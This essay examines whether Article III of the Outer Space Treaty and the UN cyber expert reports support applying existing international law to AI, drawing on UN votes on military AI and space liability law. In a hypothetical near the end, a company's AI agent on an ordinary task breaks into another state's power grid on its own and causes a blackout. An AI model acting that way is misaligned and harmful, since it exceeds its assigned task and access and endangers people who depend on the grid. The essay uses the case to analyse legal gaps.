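# Article III of the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent for applying existing international law to AI

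## What Article III and the UN cyber reports say

Article III of the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement that sets the basic rules for what states do in space, requires the treaty's parties to act there in accordance with international law, including the Charter of the United Nations. In 2013 and 2015, two UN groups of government experts concluded that international law also applies to how states use computers and networks. Article III and the experts' conclusions are both statements of applicability, meaning declarations by states that existing international law applies to a new field or technology. People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) now cite them as precedents. They argue that international law already governs what states do with AI, as it already governed their satellites and hacking, so a new treaty may be unnecessary.

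How strongly the precedents support that claim depends partly on their wording and partly on their legal force.

### Where international law comes from

No legislature makes law for all states, so their legal obligations come mainly from treaties, custom and general principles. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. Customary international law is unwritten and forms from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Without that belief, which lawyers call *opinio juris*, even a very regular practice does not create law. General principles of law are basic ideas, such as good faith, that the rest of the system relies on.

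Akande, Coco and de Souza Dias (2022), in *Drawing the Cyber Baseline*, use the term "general international law" for rules that bind all states through custom, general principles or treaties that every state has joined. Examples include the UN Charter's ban on the use of force and the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which form the core of international humanitarian law, the law that limits how armed conflict is fought and protects those not fighting. A rule can bind every state and still cover a narrow subject. The Geneva Conventions concern only armed conflict, and the customary freedom of navigation holds on the high seas but not in a state's territorial waters. Saying that international law applies to an activity therefore doesn't settle which rules apply, because each rule has its own scope.

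The general rules exist alongside special regimes, which are sets of rules that states write for one field. The space treaties form one such regime. A special regime can add to the general rules in its field or displace them.

On Earth, states had long claimed territory by discovery, occupation or annexation. Dembling and Arons (1967), both NASA lawyers at the time, report in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* that early commentators thought those rules could in principle extend to the Moon, but did not want them to. An early Soviet craft reportedly struck the Moon carrying the Soviet flag, which set off a legal discussion, although Moscow claimed no territory. States preferred to keep the existing rules out of space, but that required a new rule. Article II of the treaty displaced them by ruling out national appropriation altogether.

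When a specialized treaty has no rule on a question, general international law applies. When Colombia ratified the Outer Space Treaty in March 2024, it declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator in which satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation, is part of Colombia. The treaty has no article on reservations, the statements by which a joining state tries to limit its obligations. The Netherlands therefore objected under a customary rule that forbids reservations incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, according to Overheid.nl's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

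Article III could be declaratory, meaning that it recorded law that already applied in space, or constitutive, meaning that it made that law apply. If it was declaratory, international law applied in space before any treaty provided for this, and by the same reasoning it may already apply to AI without one. If it was constitutive, states had to act before the law applied in space, and the precedent is an argument for acting again for AI.

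### The wording of Article III

Article III, as reproduced in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, is a single sentence on how the parties "shall carry on activities in the exploration and use of outer space". Treaties ordinarily use "shall" to express an obligation. "Use" is broad. Dembling and Arons report that most delegations appeared to agree with the French delegate that it meant exploitation, and his examples were weather research, telecommunications and the possible extraction of minerals from the Moon. The duty falls on states, and a separate article makes them responsible for private operators.

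Article III next sets the standard, "in accordance with international law". The drafters listed no rules and set no date, so the phrase covers the whole body of international law and leaves it to the parties to work out which parts apply. Dembling and Arons wrote that one may wonder what principles apply in space apart from those in the UN Charter, and they could offer only analogies, such as the freedom of the seas. They thought Article III mattered mainly because it established that rules of law govern activity in space at all, "as distinct from each nation unto itself".

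The UN Charter is the only instrument that Article III names, and it limits military uses of space that the Outer Space Treaty's own arms provisions leave open. Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits the threat or use of force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Article IV of the treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, but it does not reserve the empty space between them. Several delegations questioned that omission. The United States and the Soviet Union had both launched military satellites by then, and a ban on those would have drawn the talks into disarmament. Dembling and Arons concluded that Article III covers part of the gap, because the Charter applies in space and any military use must therefore be non-aggressive.

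Article III ends by stating its purpose, "in the interest of maintaining international peace and security" and of promoting cooperation and understanding. These words are probably best read as the reason for the duty rather than a second duty. They could still matter in a dispute, because lawyers interpret a treaty partly in light of its object and purpose.

### From the 1959 committee to the treaty

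The idea behind Article III appeared about eight years before states signed it, in a non-binding 1959 report by the UN's Ad Hoc Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The committee considered the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when the first satellites flew and countries proceeded on the premise that a launch was permissible whatever territory the craft passed over. It thought this practice might have begun "the recognition or establishment of a generally accepted rule" that space is open to all on equal terms, in accordance with "existing or future international law and agreements". The committee was reasoning cautiously from practice towards customary law, and its phrase "recognition or establishment" left open whether states were finding a rule or making one.

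A permanent committee took over the subject. At its first meeting, in late 1961, its members agreed on a draft resolution from the United States, which the General Assembly adopted on 20 December as resolution 1721. In it, the Assembly commended two principles to states "for their guidance": that international law, including the Charter, "applies to outer space and celestial bodies", and that space and celestial bodies are free for all to explore and use and not open to national appropriation. So from the beginning, the Assembly paired the statement that existing law applies with a new rule that changed what existing law might have allowed.

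On 13 December 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 1962, the Declaration of Legal Principles. Tate (2006) sets the key passages side by side in *The Status of the Outer Space Treaty at International Law*. The wording changed from a description in resolution 1721, that the law "applies", to an instruction in paragraph 4 of the 1963 declaration, that states' activities "shall be carried on in accordance with international law". The declaration was still only a resolution. According to Dembling and Arons, it lacked the contractually binding character of a treaty but reflected an international understanding and so provided evidence of customary law.

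The treaty followed quickly once both superpowers wanted one. President Johnson proposed it on 7 May 1966, listing five elements on matters such as sovereignty claims, astronauts and weapons, but no general reference to international law. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 30 May with four principles, and on 16 June each side submitted a full draft. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. Several non-aligned and pro-Western delegations preferred the wider scope, so the United States accepted it.

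The American and Soviet drafts both referred to international law. The committee's 28-member Legal Subcommittee took Article III almost word for word from the Soviet draft, which restated paragraph 4 of the 1963 declaration. The American delegate said the Soviet wording was acceptable, and debate on the substance ended moments after it began. The two sides argued well into the autumn, however, over whether astronauts could use military equipment on the Moon. The quick agreement on Article III is good evidence that nobody objected to the principle, but it also means the delegates left almost no record of which rules they thought would apply in space.

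The General Assembly endorsed the finished text on 19 December 1966. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *Status of International Agreements Relating to Activities in Outer Space* (2020). It was the only text in this sequence that was binding in its own right, and it binds only its parties. Secure World Foundation (2025), a space policy group, counted 116 parties. Latvia joined in May 2025 and Malaysia in October, bringing the total to 118. Many of the UN's 193 members are therefore not parties, but they are still bound by the Charter and by any other rules in the treaty that are also customary international law.

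The evidence suggests that Article III was declaratory but does not settle the matter. Tate describes a dispute among early space lawyers. Most held that the fundamental principles of international law applied in space even before the first resolutions. A minority thought that only certain "moral norms" carried over, because space law was a new and distinct area. The word "applies" in Resolution 1721 fits the majority's view. Dembling and Arons thought there could hardly be any dispute over the theoretical application of international law to space, but in the same pages they describe Article III as "making" that law applicable, which is constitutive language. Tate considers the debate moot after the resolutions and the treaty. That seems right, because once the parties had accepted a binding duty, they did not have to decide whether the law had already applied.

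Even if Article III only restated law that already applied in space, a party that uses force unlawfully there now breaches the Outer Space Treaty as well as the UN Charter.

### What the cyber experts concluded

The same question arose for information technology half a century later. The General Assembly has discussed information security since 1998, and from 2004 it set up Groups of Governmental Experts on information and communications technologies in international security (cyber GGEs). Delerue (2018), in *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, counts five up to 2017. They worked by consensus, so any member could block a report, and the first group produced none.

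The group that reported in 2013 had experts from fifteen states: the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) plus Argentina, Australia, Belarus, Canada, Egypt, Estonia, Germany, India, Indonesia and Japan. The 2015 group had experts from twenty. The five permanent members stayed, as did Belarus, Egypt, Estonia, Germany and Japan, and Brazil, Colombia, Ghana, Israel, Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico, Pakistan, South Korea and Spain joined. The experts represented their governments. Estonia sent its foreign ministry's legal adviser in 2015, but most of the others were diplomats, cyber coordinators or security officials, and the result was a negotiated text more than a legal opinion.

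The central sentence is paragraph 19 of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013), also known by its document number, A/68/98. "International law, and in particular the Charter of the United Nations, is applicable", the experts wrote, and is essential to peace and stability. The next four paragraphs give this some content:

- Paragraph 20: state sovereignty, and the norms that flow from it, apply to what states do with these technologies and to their jurisdiction over infrastructure on their territory.
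- Paragraph 21: efforts to secure the technologies must go together with respect for human rights.
- Paragraph 22: states should cooperate more closely against criminal and terrorist use.
- Paragraph 23: states must meet their obligations regarding internationally wrongful acts (breaches of international law) attributable to them, and must not use proxies to commit such acts. They should seek to ensure that non-state actors do not use their territory for unlawful purposes.

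The experts used "must" where they were confident that an obligation already existed, and "should" where they were not confident or could not agree that one did.

Just Security's *International Law and the UN GGE Report on Information Security*, a commentary on the 2015 report, describes the 2013 report as a compromise between states that wanted to negotiate new legal norms, such as Russia, and states that thought existing law was adequate, such as the United States. Paragraph 19 reflects the second position. In paragraph 16, the experts accommodated the first by calling for further study of how existing norms apply and adding that, given the "unique attributes" of the technologies, "additional norms could be developed over time". They deliberately left room for new rules, which weakens the 2013 report as an argument against a new treaty.

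The 2015 group was explicitly mandated to study how international law applies, and the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), document A/70/174, has a separate section on this. Paragraph 24 repeats the 2013 conclusion. Paragraph 25 describes adherence to international law as an essential framework for states' actions. Paragraph 26 lists the principles the experts considered central: sovereign equality, peaceful settlement of disputes, the ban on the threat or use of force, respect for human rights, and non-intervention in other states' internal affairs. Paragraph 27 restates the point on sovereignty.

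Most of the new material is in paragraph 28, a list of "non-exhaustive views". The experts agreed that existing obligations under international law "are applicable to State use of ICTs" (information and communications technologies), a more direct statement than any in the earlier report. They also agreed that the Charter applies "in its entirety". On attribution, they said that tracing an operation to a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusations should be substantiated.

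The text is vague on armed conflict. It never uses the term "international humanitarian law". In paragraph 28(d) the group "notes the established international legal principles", including, "where applicable", humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. Lawyers recognise these as core principles of humanitarian law; distinction, for instance, is the duty to direct attacks at fighters and military targets, not civilians. But theפhrase "where applicable" leaves open where the principles apply. The text doesn't use the term "self-defence" either. Paragraph 28(c) refers only to an "inherent right of States to take measures" consistent with international law, which Western diplomats took as an unmistakable reference to Article 51 of the Charter. According to Just Security, China and others resisted naming either body of law, and the argument against naming self-defence was that it would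 implicitly sanction offensive cyber operations. Michele Markoff, the American expert, said afterwards that "a few key States" had contested more robust statements.

Akande and colleagues list paragraph 28(d) among the passages in which states recognised that humanitarian law applies, though they also rely on a later report. Just Security called the wording "far from a clear acknowledgement", which is the better reading of the 2015 text alone.

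The 2015 report also lists "voluntary, non-binding norms" of responsible behaviour, separately from its section on law. One is that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts. The report treats this norm as voluntary, but it closely resembles the duty of due diligence, which many lawyers regard as already binding. The International Court of Justice set out that duty in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949, holding that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights.

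### A treaty article and two consensus reports

The General Assembly endorsed the two cyber reports' conclusion that international law applies by consensus in resolution 70/237 of 30 December 2015. This mattered politically because, by Delerue's count, only 38 states had sat on any of the five groups, less than a fifth of the UN's membership, and the resolution put the rest on record as well. The endorsement did not turn the reports into law, but it can serve as evidence of what states believe the law to be. Dembling and Arons gave roughly the same weight to the unanimous declaration of 1963.

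The UN cyber reports therefore differ greatly from Article III in legal form. Article III would bind its parties even if the minority of early space lawyers had been right that no international law applied in space before 1967, because the parties promised to follow international law there. The cyber findings contain no such promise, and a group of experts has no power to make law for states. The group's conclusions can only be declaratory, which means they can describe how existing international law applies to cyber operations but cannot extend it.

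This is awkward for an argument about AI. Article III is binding, but it is part of a new treaty with sixteen other articles, several of which created new rules for states. The UN cyber reports involved no new treaty and are not binding. In legal form, their closest counterpart in space law is resolution 1721 of 1961, which offered its principles to states as guidance. The binding treaty followed just over five years later.

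## The case that existing international law already governs AI

The strongest form of the case for relying on existing law holds that general international law covered AI from the start, because general rules apply to whatever states do unless states have limited them. On this view, Resolution 1721 and the cyber findings only confirmed what was already true, so the case doesn't depend on either being binding. Akande and colleagues developed the fullest version of this argument for cyber operations, and most of it applies to AI unchanged.

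### Why general rules apply by default

Akande and colleagues start from the scope of individual rules. Some are confined to one field, as freedom of navigation is to the high seas, but many are not. A state may not arrest another country's serving head of state, regardless of where or how it does so. In an armed conflict, it may not direct attacks at civilians, whatever weapon it uses. Lawyers determine a rule's limits by interpreting it, and on this view they may not add a limit that neither the text nor state practice supports.

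Akande and colleagues dispute the argument that cyberspace needs its own rules because it is a separate "domain", like land, sea, air and outer space. They trace the idea of domains to the law of armed conflict, where it helps lawyers sort the rules but exempts nobody from them. The First Geneva Convention protects wounded soldiers on land and the Second protects those at sea, but many of the rules that protect civilians apply everywhere. Akande and colleagues also doubt that cyberspace is a domain at all, because it consists of cables, computers, software and the people who use them, all located somewhere in the physical world. It is even easier to deny that AI is a domain, since few people would describe it as a place.

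Proponents argue that existing international law covers AI, however new the technology, because international law is technology-neutral, meaning that it applies whatever tool a state uses unless a rule provides otherwise. Domestic law works in much the same way. Contract law, for example, still applied when people began making agreements by telephone. Some duties even grow as technology advances. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, wrote that states must keep up with technological and scientific change to prevent hazardous activities from harming other countries.

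Akande and colleagues derive a burden of proof from these steps. Anyone who claims that a general rule does not apply to a technology must show that states have exempted the technology through a general practice that they accept as law. Nobody has to show that states have followed the rule with that particular technology. This is the most contestable step in the argument. They cite other scholars who make a similar point, but no court that has allocated the burden this way.

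Proponents also argue that a specific rule can follow from a general one, which answers the objection that each field needs its own custom. Some scholars read the *Corfu Channel* judgment as deriving Albania's specific duty to warn British ships about mines from the general duty of due diligence. Such a deduction raises a strong presumption that the specific rule exists, so less practice and *opinio juris* are needed to confirm it.

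Akande and colleagues argue that voluntary norms do not weaken the default either. The United Kingdom has argued that no binding rule of due diligence exists yet for cyberspace, since states have described due diligence as a non-binding norm. Akande and colleagues point to another norm on the 2015 list, under which a state should not damage critical infrastructure "contrary to its obligations under international law". This norm would contradict itself if calling it voluntary cancelled the legal duty behind it. This matters for AI because governments have so far agreed mostly on voluntary principles.

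### The *Nuclear Weapons* opinion

The main judicial support is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In paragraph 39, the Court observed that the UN Charter's provisions on force, Articles 2(4), 42 and 51, mention no specific weapons. It concluded that they apply to "any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed".

The Court then turned to humanitarian law. In paragraph 85 it recorded that the vast majority of states and writers had no doubt that this law applied to nuclear weapons, and in paragraph 86 it agreed. The Court conceded that most of humanitarian law predated nuclear weapons, that the conferences that updated the law in 1949 and in 1974–77 had left them aside, and that they differ from conventional weapons in kind as well as in degree. It held that the established principles nonetheless apply to all weapons,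 "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future".

That reasoning easily covers an AI-guided weapon, but the opinion gives less help outside armed conflict. In paragraph 86 the Court relied on the "intrinsically humanitarian character" of the principles, which is no reason to extend a rule such as due diligence to a new field. Paragraph 39 is more useful because the Court looked for a limit in the text and found none. Akande and colleagues apply the same test.

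Advisory opinions are not binding, although they carry great weight. This one also shows that law can apply to a technology without settling whether a particular use of it is lawful. The Court found that the law applied to nuclear weapons, but could not decide whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

### Israel's objection

Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schondorf, gave the most careful objection to the default in December 2020. He said that nobody can automatically presume that a customary rule from a physical domain applies in the cyber domain, and he proposed two checks. The practice behind the rule must be closely related to the cyber activity, and the *opinio juris* behind it must not have been specific to the original domain. On due diligence, he saw little practice beyond voluntary cooperation, such as between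 national computer emergency teams, and no sign that states thought the law required even that. Argentina and the United Kingdom have also rejected a binding due diligence duty in cyberspace, and New Zealand has seriously questioned one.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since both would examine the practice and beliefs behind each rule to see whether states meant it for one field only. They differ over what to do when that evidence doesn't settle the question. This is common, and Akande and colleagues note that most states had not yet given any view on how international law applies in cyberspace. They would presume that the rule applies in such cases, while Schondorf would not. They argue that specific customary rules develop out of general ones, so anyone who demands fresh proof in every field misunderstands how custom works.

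Schondorf's caution seems reasonable for some rules. How states have treated mines in a strait is not obviously evidence of what they accept about software. But his objection concerns only customary law. The UN Charter and the Geneva Conventions are treaties, so the ban on force and much of humanitarian law would apply to AI even if he were entirely right. His objection would matter most for due diligence, which a state might need to invoke if someone used AI systems located in a neighbouring country against it.

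Israel doubts the default but does not want a treaty. In November 2025 its delegate told the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security, that cyberspace needed no new binding instrument, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate said states should first reach a common understanding of how existing law applies and only then consider new rules.

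### What the two precedents add

If Article III and the cyber findings are both declaratory, they support the default well, because twice in about fifty years states faced a new technology and recognised that existing law already covered it. Article III also counts against Schondorf's approach. In 1967 states had only ten years of practice in space, and almost none on most questions, yet the parties accepted the whole of international law there without checking it rule by rule.

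That last point fails if Article III was constitutive, because then the parties did not need existing law to apply by default. Applying existing law to AI would likewise require a treaty, though a single clause on the subject could be enough. A General Assembly resolution would not suffice, since it cannot bind states. Anyone who uses Article III to argue against a new treaty therefore has to read it as declaratory, a reading that the history supports but does not prove.

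The cyber findings carry no such risk, because government experts can only describe the law. Their weakness is that the experts gave no reasons for them, which left open whether existing law applied because general rules always do or because states had come to accept it for these technologies in particular.

### From cyber operations to AI

The Just Security symposium essay *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* argues that international law already covers states' use of AI and some uses by individuals and companies. For instance, the principle of non-intervention forbids states from using AI to influence another country's elections or attack its critical sectors. Individuals may not commit international crimes, whether or not they use AI. The claim is weaker for companies, which have a "social responsibility" to respect human rights rather than a legal duty.

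Applying old rules to AI requires what the essay calls "evolutionary interpretation", which means reading existing rules in light of new facts. Lawyers would have to understand what is unusual about the technology, including its versatility, speed and scale.

The essay treats a treaty as possible but "not a given". States should first work out what existing law requires of them when they use AI, and then ask whether it leaves gaps, whether it protects vulnerable people and whether it needs more detail. Treaties take years and much political will, and the technology may outpace them. Negotiators looking for consensus might also weaken standards that already bind states. This last risk is probably the most serious, because a special regime can displace general rules, and a weak one could leave states with fewer duties than they have now.

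The model is the work on applying international law to cyber operations. Alongside the UN talks, independent experts wrote the *Tallinn Manuals*, which are detailed guides to the subject, and several governments published their own positions. The essay credits these efforts with significant progress.

Antonio Coco, one of Akande's co-authors, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) that existing law governs AI in armed conflict. He says the prevailing consensus among states is that this law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The duties to distinguish civilians from fighters, keep civilian harm proportionate and take precautions apply whether a person or an AI system carries out an attack. He adds that technology neutrality does not by itself resolve the difficulties, since machine-learning systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar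 conditions and it may be unclear who is responsible for a violation.

None of these three works cites Article III, although it is legally binding and the cyber half of the precedent is not. Akande and colleagues rely on the cyber reports, the Just Security essay on the wider cyber discussions, and Coco on what states have since affirmed about AI. Article III may be missing because it was part of a new treaty, which makes it an awkward example for people who doubt that AI needs one.

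### What states have affirmed about military AI

The nearest equivalents of Article III for AI concern weapons and armed forces. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms, endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. Under the first principle, humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems". The word "continues" indicates that the principle restates existing law. Other principles keep humans responsible for decisions to use weapons and provide for legal reviews of new ones.

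The General Assembly followed in 2023 with resolution 78/241, which, according to the Lieber Institute article, affirmed that the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons. Resolution 79/62 added international criminal law in 2024. On 24 December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI more broadly, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The Assembly adopted a second resolution with the same title, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (resolution 80/58), on 1 December 2025.

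In both, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to "matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. The phrase means that the law applies wherever one of its rules already covers the conduct. Humanitarian law regulates attacks, so it covers an attack by an AI-guided drone, but there may be no rule that covers the training of a military model. A state can therefore support the paragraph without accepting that any particular rule applies to research or testing. The phrase is close in effect to "where applicable" in the 2015 cyber report, and it is consistent with the argument by Akande and colleagues that each rule has its own scope.

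States voted on these texts several times. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* gives the committee figures for 2024. Its *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives those for 2025, and its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the final vote.

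| Vote on military AI | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2024, whole text | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| First Committee, 2025, paragraph affirming that international law applies | 144 | 1 | 12 |
| First Committee, 2025, whole text | 163 | 5 | 5 |
| General Assembly, 2025, whole text | 167 | 5 | 5 |

Russia and North Korea voted against in 2024, and the United States voted in favour. In the Assembly in 2025, Burundi, Israel and the United States joined them in voting against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

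### What the opponents objected to

The United States cast the only vote against the paragraph on international law. Its delegate gave two reasons for opposing the resolution. The first was that the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". As Klare (2025) points out in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, this fits President Trump's stated aim of American dominance in the technology. The second was that the paragraph lists human rights law among the applicable rules, and the United States rejected that law as irrelevant to the topic. It did not deny that the UN Charter or humanitarian law applies.

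Russia abstained on the paragraph and also thought it counterproductive to bring in human rights law. It objected mainly to the Western concept of "responsible use", which it said rests on criteria unknown to humanitarian law, and to holding extra meetings when the UN already had a suitable forum. But it also complained that the sponsors had ignored its call to analyse how existing law applies to AI-based weapons, so its position on applicability is less clear than the American one.

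The disagreement can be narrow. India, for example, voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph. *India's Explanations of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) records its view that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that India accepts no human rights obligations in such conflict.

Iran came closest to denying that existing international law applies to AI by default. Its delegate called it "premature" to claim that international law, including humanitarian law, is fully applicable to AI, and wanted a comprehensive study first. Cuba, which also abstained on the paragraph, said states should not force the idea that international law applies to cyberspace, and asked for binding rules instead. Egypt voted in favour and wanted stronger language on the full applicability of international law.

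In its *Nuclear Weapons* opinion, the Court said that General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of *opinio juris*, but that large numbers of negative votes and abstentions weaken that evidence. The paragraph on military AI received 144 votes in favour and one against, so it is strong evidence that states believe existing law applies. It would probably have received even more support without the reference to human rights law.

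States also met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for informal exchanges under resolution 80/58, after which UNODA was to send a factual summary to the First Committee. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States did not attend. Some participants worried that military AI could undermine compliance with humanitarian law, a concern that makes sense only if that law applies. Participants discussed measures ranging from voluntary pledges to a binding ban on AI in targeting systems but reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure.

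### Civilian AI

States have affirmed less about civilian AI, and what they have affirmed mostly concerns human rights. General Assembly resolution 78/265, adopted without a vote in March 2024, calls for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems outside the military domain. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft with similar wording. The draft leaves out military uses and was due for a vote in the full Assembly in December, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. Russia thus accepts human rights as a standard for civilian AI, though it resists human rights law in the military texts.

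EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, reports a vote of 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions; Kommersant gives 42 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected, and states divided over the UN's role in discussions of AI. By the Court's 1996 standard, a vote this divided is weak evidence of *opinio juris*, even if few opposing states would dispute the draft's sentence on human rights.

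## The case for writing new rules for AI

The states that negotiated the Outer Space Treaty applied existing international law to space in Article III, and they also wrote new duties into the treaty. This is the best reply to people who cite the treaty as a reason not to write one for AI. Advocates of new rules can accept that general international law covers AI by default and still argue that it lacks the rules AI most needs.

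### What the rest of the treaty added

Articles II and IV, which ban national appropriation of outer space and weapons of mass destruction in orbit, went beyond general international law. The International Court of Justice found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in custom or treaties nearly thirty years later, in the same *Nuclear Weapons* opinion that supporters of existing law rely on. The law on the use of force would have applied to a warhead in orbit but would not have prohibited placing it there.

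Article VI makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of private operators, and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those operators. Nobody could have deduced this rule from existing custom, because under general international law a state is usually not responsible for what a private company does. Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies in. Article VII adds that a state that launches an object is liable for the damage the object causes to other states.

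Verity Harding, then a researcher at Google DeepMind and a Cambridge fellow, proposed the 1967 treaty as a model for an international agreement on AI. According to the news site Quartz, she pointed out that the superpowers had reached it "at a time at least as unsafe and complicated as today's world". She also approved of its modest scope. The negotiators kept to points they could agree on, so a legal framework existed before anyone landed on the Moon. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation replied that fixed rules go out of date, and that states would also need a body to adjust them. He added that businesses already used algorithms everywhere, unlike rockets in the 1960s. He objected more to the design of an agreement than to the need for one.

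In her 2024 book *AI Needs You*, Harding called AI "a blank sheet for global norms". Chesterman (2025) disagrees in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay that covers the book, arguing that neither space nor AI was ever truly blank. He is right, but the case for new rules is stronger without Harding's claim. The drafters of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty added new duties to international law they already accepted, and negotiators could do the same for AI.

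### A satellite falls on a factory

Suppose a company launches a satellite from state A, and the satellite later falls on a factory in state B. Both states are parties to the Outer Space Treaty and to the 1972 Liability Convention, which turned the treaty's Article VII into detailed rules. B has to prove that it suffered damage and that A was a "launching State", meaning one that launched the object, procured the launch or provided the territory or facility for it. B does not have to prove that anyone was careless, that A broke a rule or that A knew of a fault. A can escape liability only in narrow circumstances, such as gross negligence by B.

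A pays B even though a company owned the satellite. A can then recover the money from the company if A's own law allows it.

Liability without fault had two main justifications, according to the space lawyer von der Dunk, in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*. Victims might lack the technology to find out why a satellite failed, and spaceflight was close to what lawyers call an ultra-hazardous activity. For collisions in space, where both operators presumably have advanced technology, the drafters required proof of fault but never defined "fault".

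The best-known claim concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor. It broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up. In January 1979 it claimed about C$6 million, for only the extra costs the incident had caused. Canada based the claim on the Liability Convention and Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, and separately on general principles of international law.

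The Soviet Union acknowledged that the satellite was its own, so the difficult question was whether Canada had suffered "damage". The Convention covers death, injury and loss of or damage to property, but doesn't mention clean-up costs. Canada argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was damage to property. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in full and final settlement, without admitting liability.

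Canada waited three years and received half of what it had claimed. But it never had to prove that Soviet engineers had been negligent, which would have been very hard to do from Canada.

### An AI agent shuts down a power grid

Suppose a private company in state A runs an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. During an ordinary assignment, the agent breaks into the control systems of state B's power grid and causes a blackout. Nobody at the company told it to do this, and A's government did not know. No treaty makes A liable in the way the Liability Convention would for damage caused by a space object, so B has to show that A breached an obligation under general international law.

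B would start with attribution, the rules for deciding whose conduct counts as a state's own. A state is responsible for its own organs, for bodies that exercise governmental authority, for private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test of control in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the Court did not attribute their violations of humanitarian law to it, because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, B could not attribute the AI company's conduct to A merely because A had licensed or subsidised the company.

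If A had hired the company for an intelligence operation, B would have a better argument, but B would still have to connect A's instructions to the attack on the grid. General law does not settle how to make that connection when the agent chose the target itself.

B could instead argue that A breached its own duty of due diligence. This does not require attribution, but B would first have to establish that the duty binds states in this field, which Argentina, Israel and the United Kingdom dispute for cyber operations. B would then have to prove that A knew, or perhaps should have known, what was happening and failed to take reasonable steps. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court refused to infer knowledge merely from a state's control of its territory, although it allowed the victim to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. An AI agent might finish its work in minutes, before any official could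 intervene, so B would have to argue that A should have regulated the company beforehand. No court has decided how much supervision of AI developers due diligence requires.

The ban on intervention is even less useful to B. It applies to states, so B would again have to attribute the conduct to A. It also prohibits only coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, such as its economic or foreign policy. A blackout that nobody intended, with no demand attached, probably isn't coercion. The ban would fit well if A's government had used the agent to force B to lift sanctions. General international law is much better suited to a deliberate attack by a state than to an accident at a private company.

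Even if B proved a breach, it would probably have to show that proper precautions would have prevented the blackout. An international court could hear the case only with A's consent, which A might already have given. B's power company could instead sue the developer in A's courts. That might be more realistic, but its chances would depend on A's domestic law.

The International Law Commission recognised a similar gap for hazardous industries. In 2006 it recommended that states make operators compensate foreign victims even if the victims cannot prove fault, but the recommendation is not binding.

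The reasons for liability without fault in space apply fairly well to the blackout. B cannot inspect the model, and the company holds the records that might explain what the agent did. An equivalent of the launching state is harder to choose. Launches are few and visible, whereas an agent might use a model trained in one country, run on servers in another and take instructions from a user in a third. Negotiators could borrow the aim of Article VII, but they would have to write their own definitions.

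### Systems that act alone and companies that build them

In von der Dunk's account, lawmakers have always addressed people, or institutions that people run, and treated technology as something that helps them act. He thinks advanced AI could become a "creator" of activities in its own right, and leaves open whether space law, including even the concept of a "launching State", would then be adequate. His doubt is most serious for rules that depend on what someone knew or intended. It seems weaker for liability without fault, since a claimant under the Liability Convention has to show who launched the satellite, not who chose its path.

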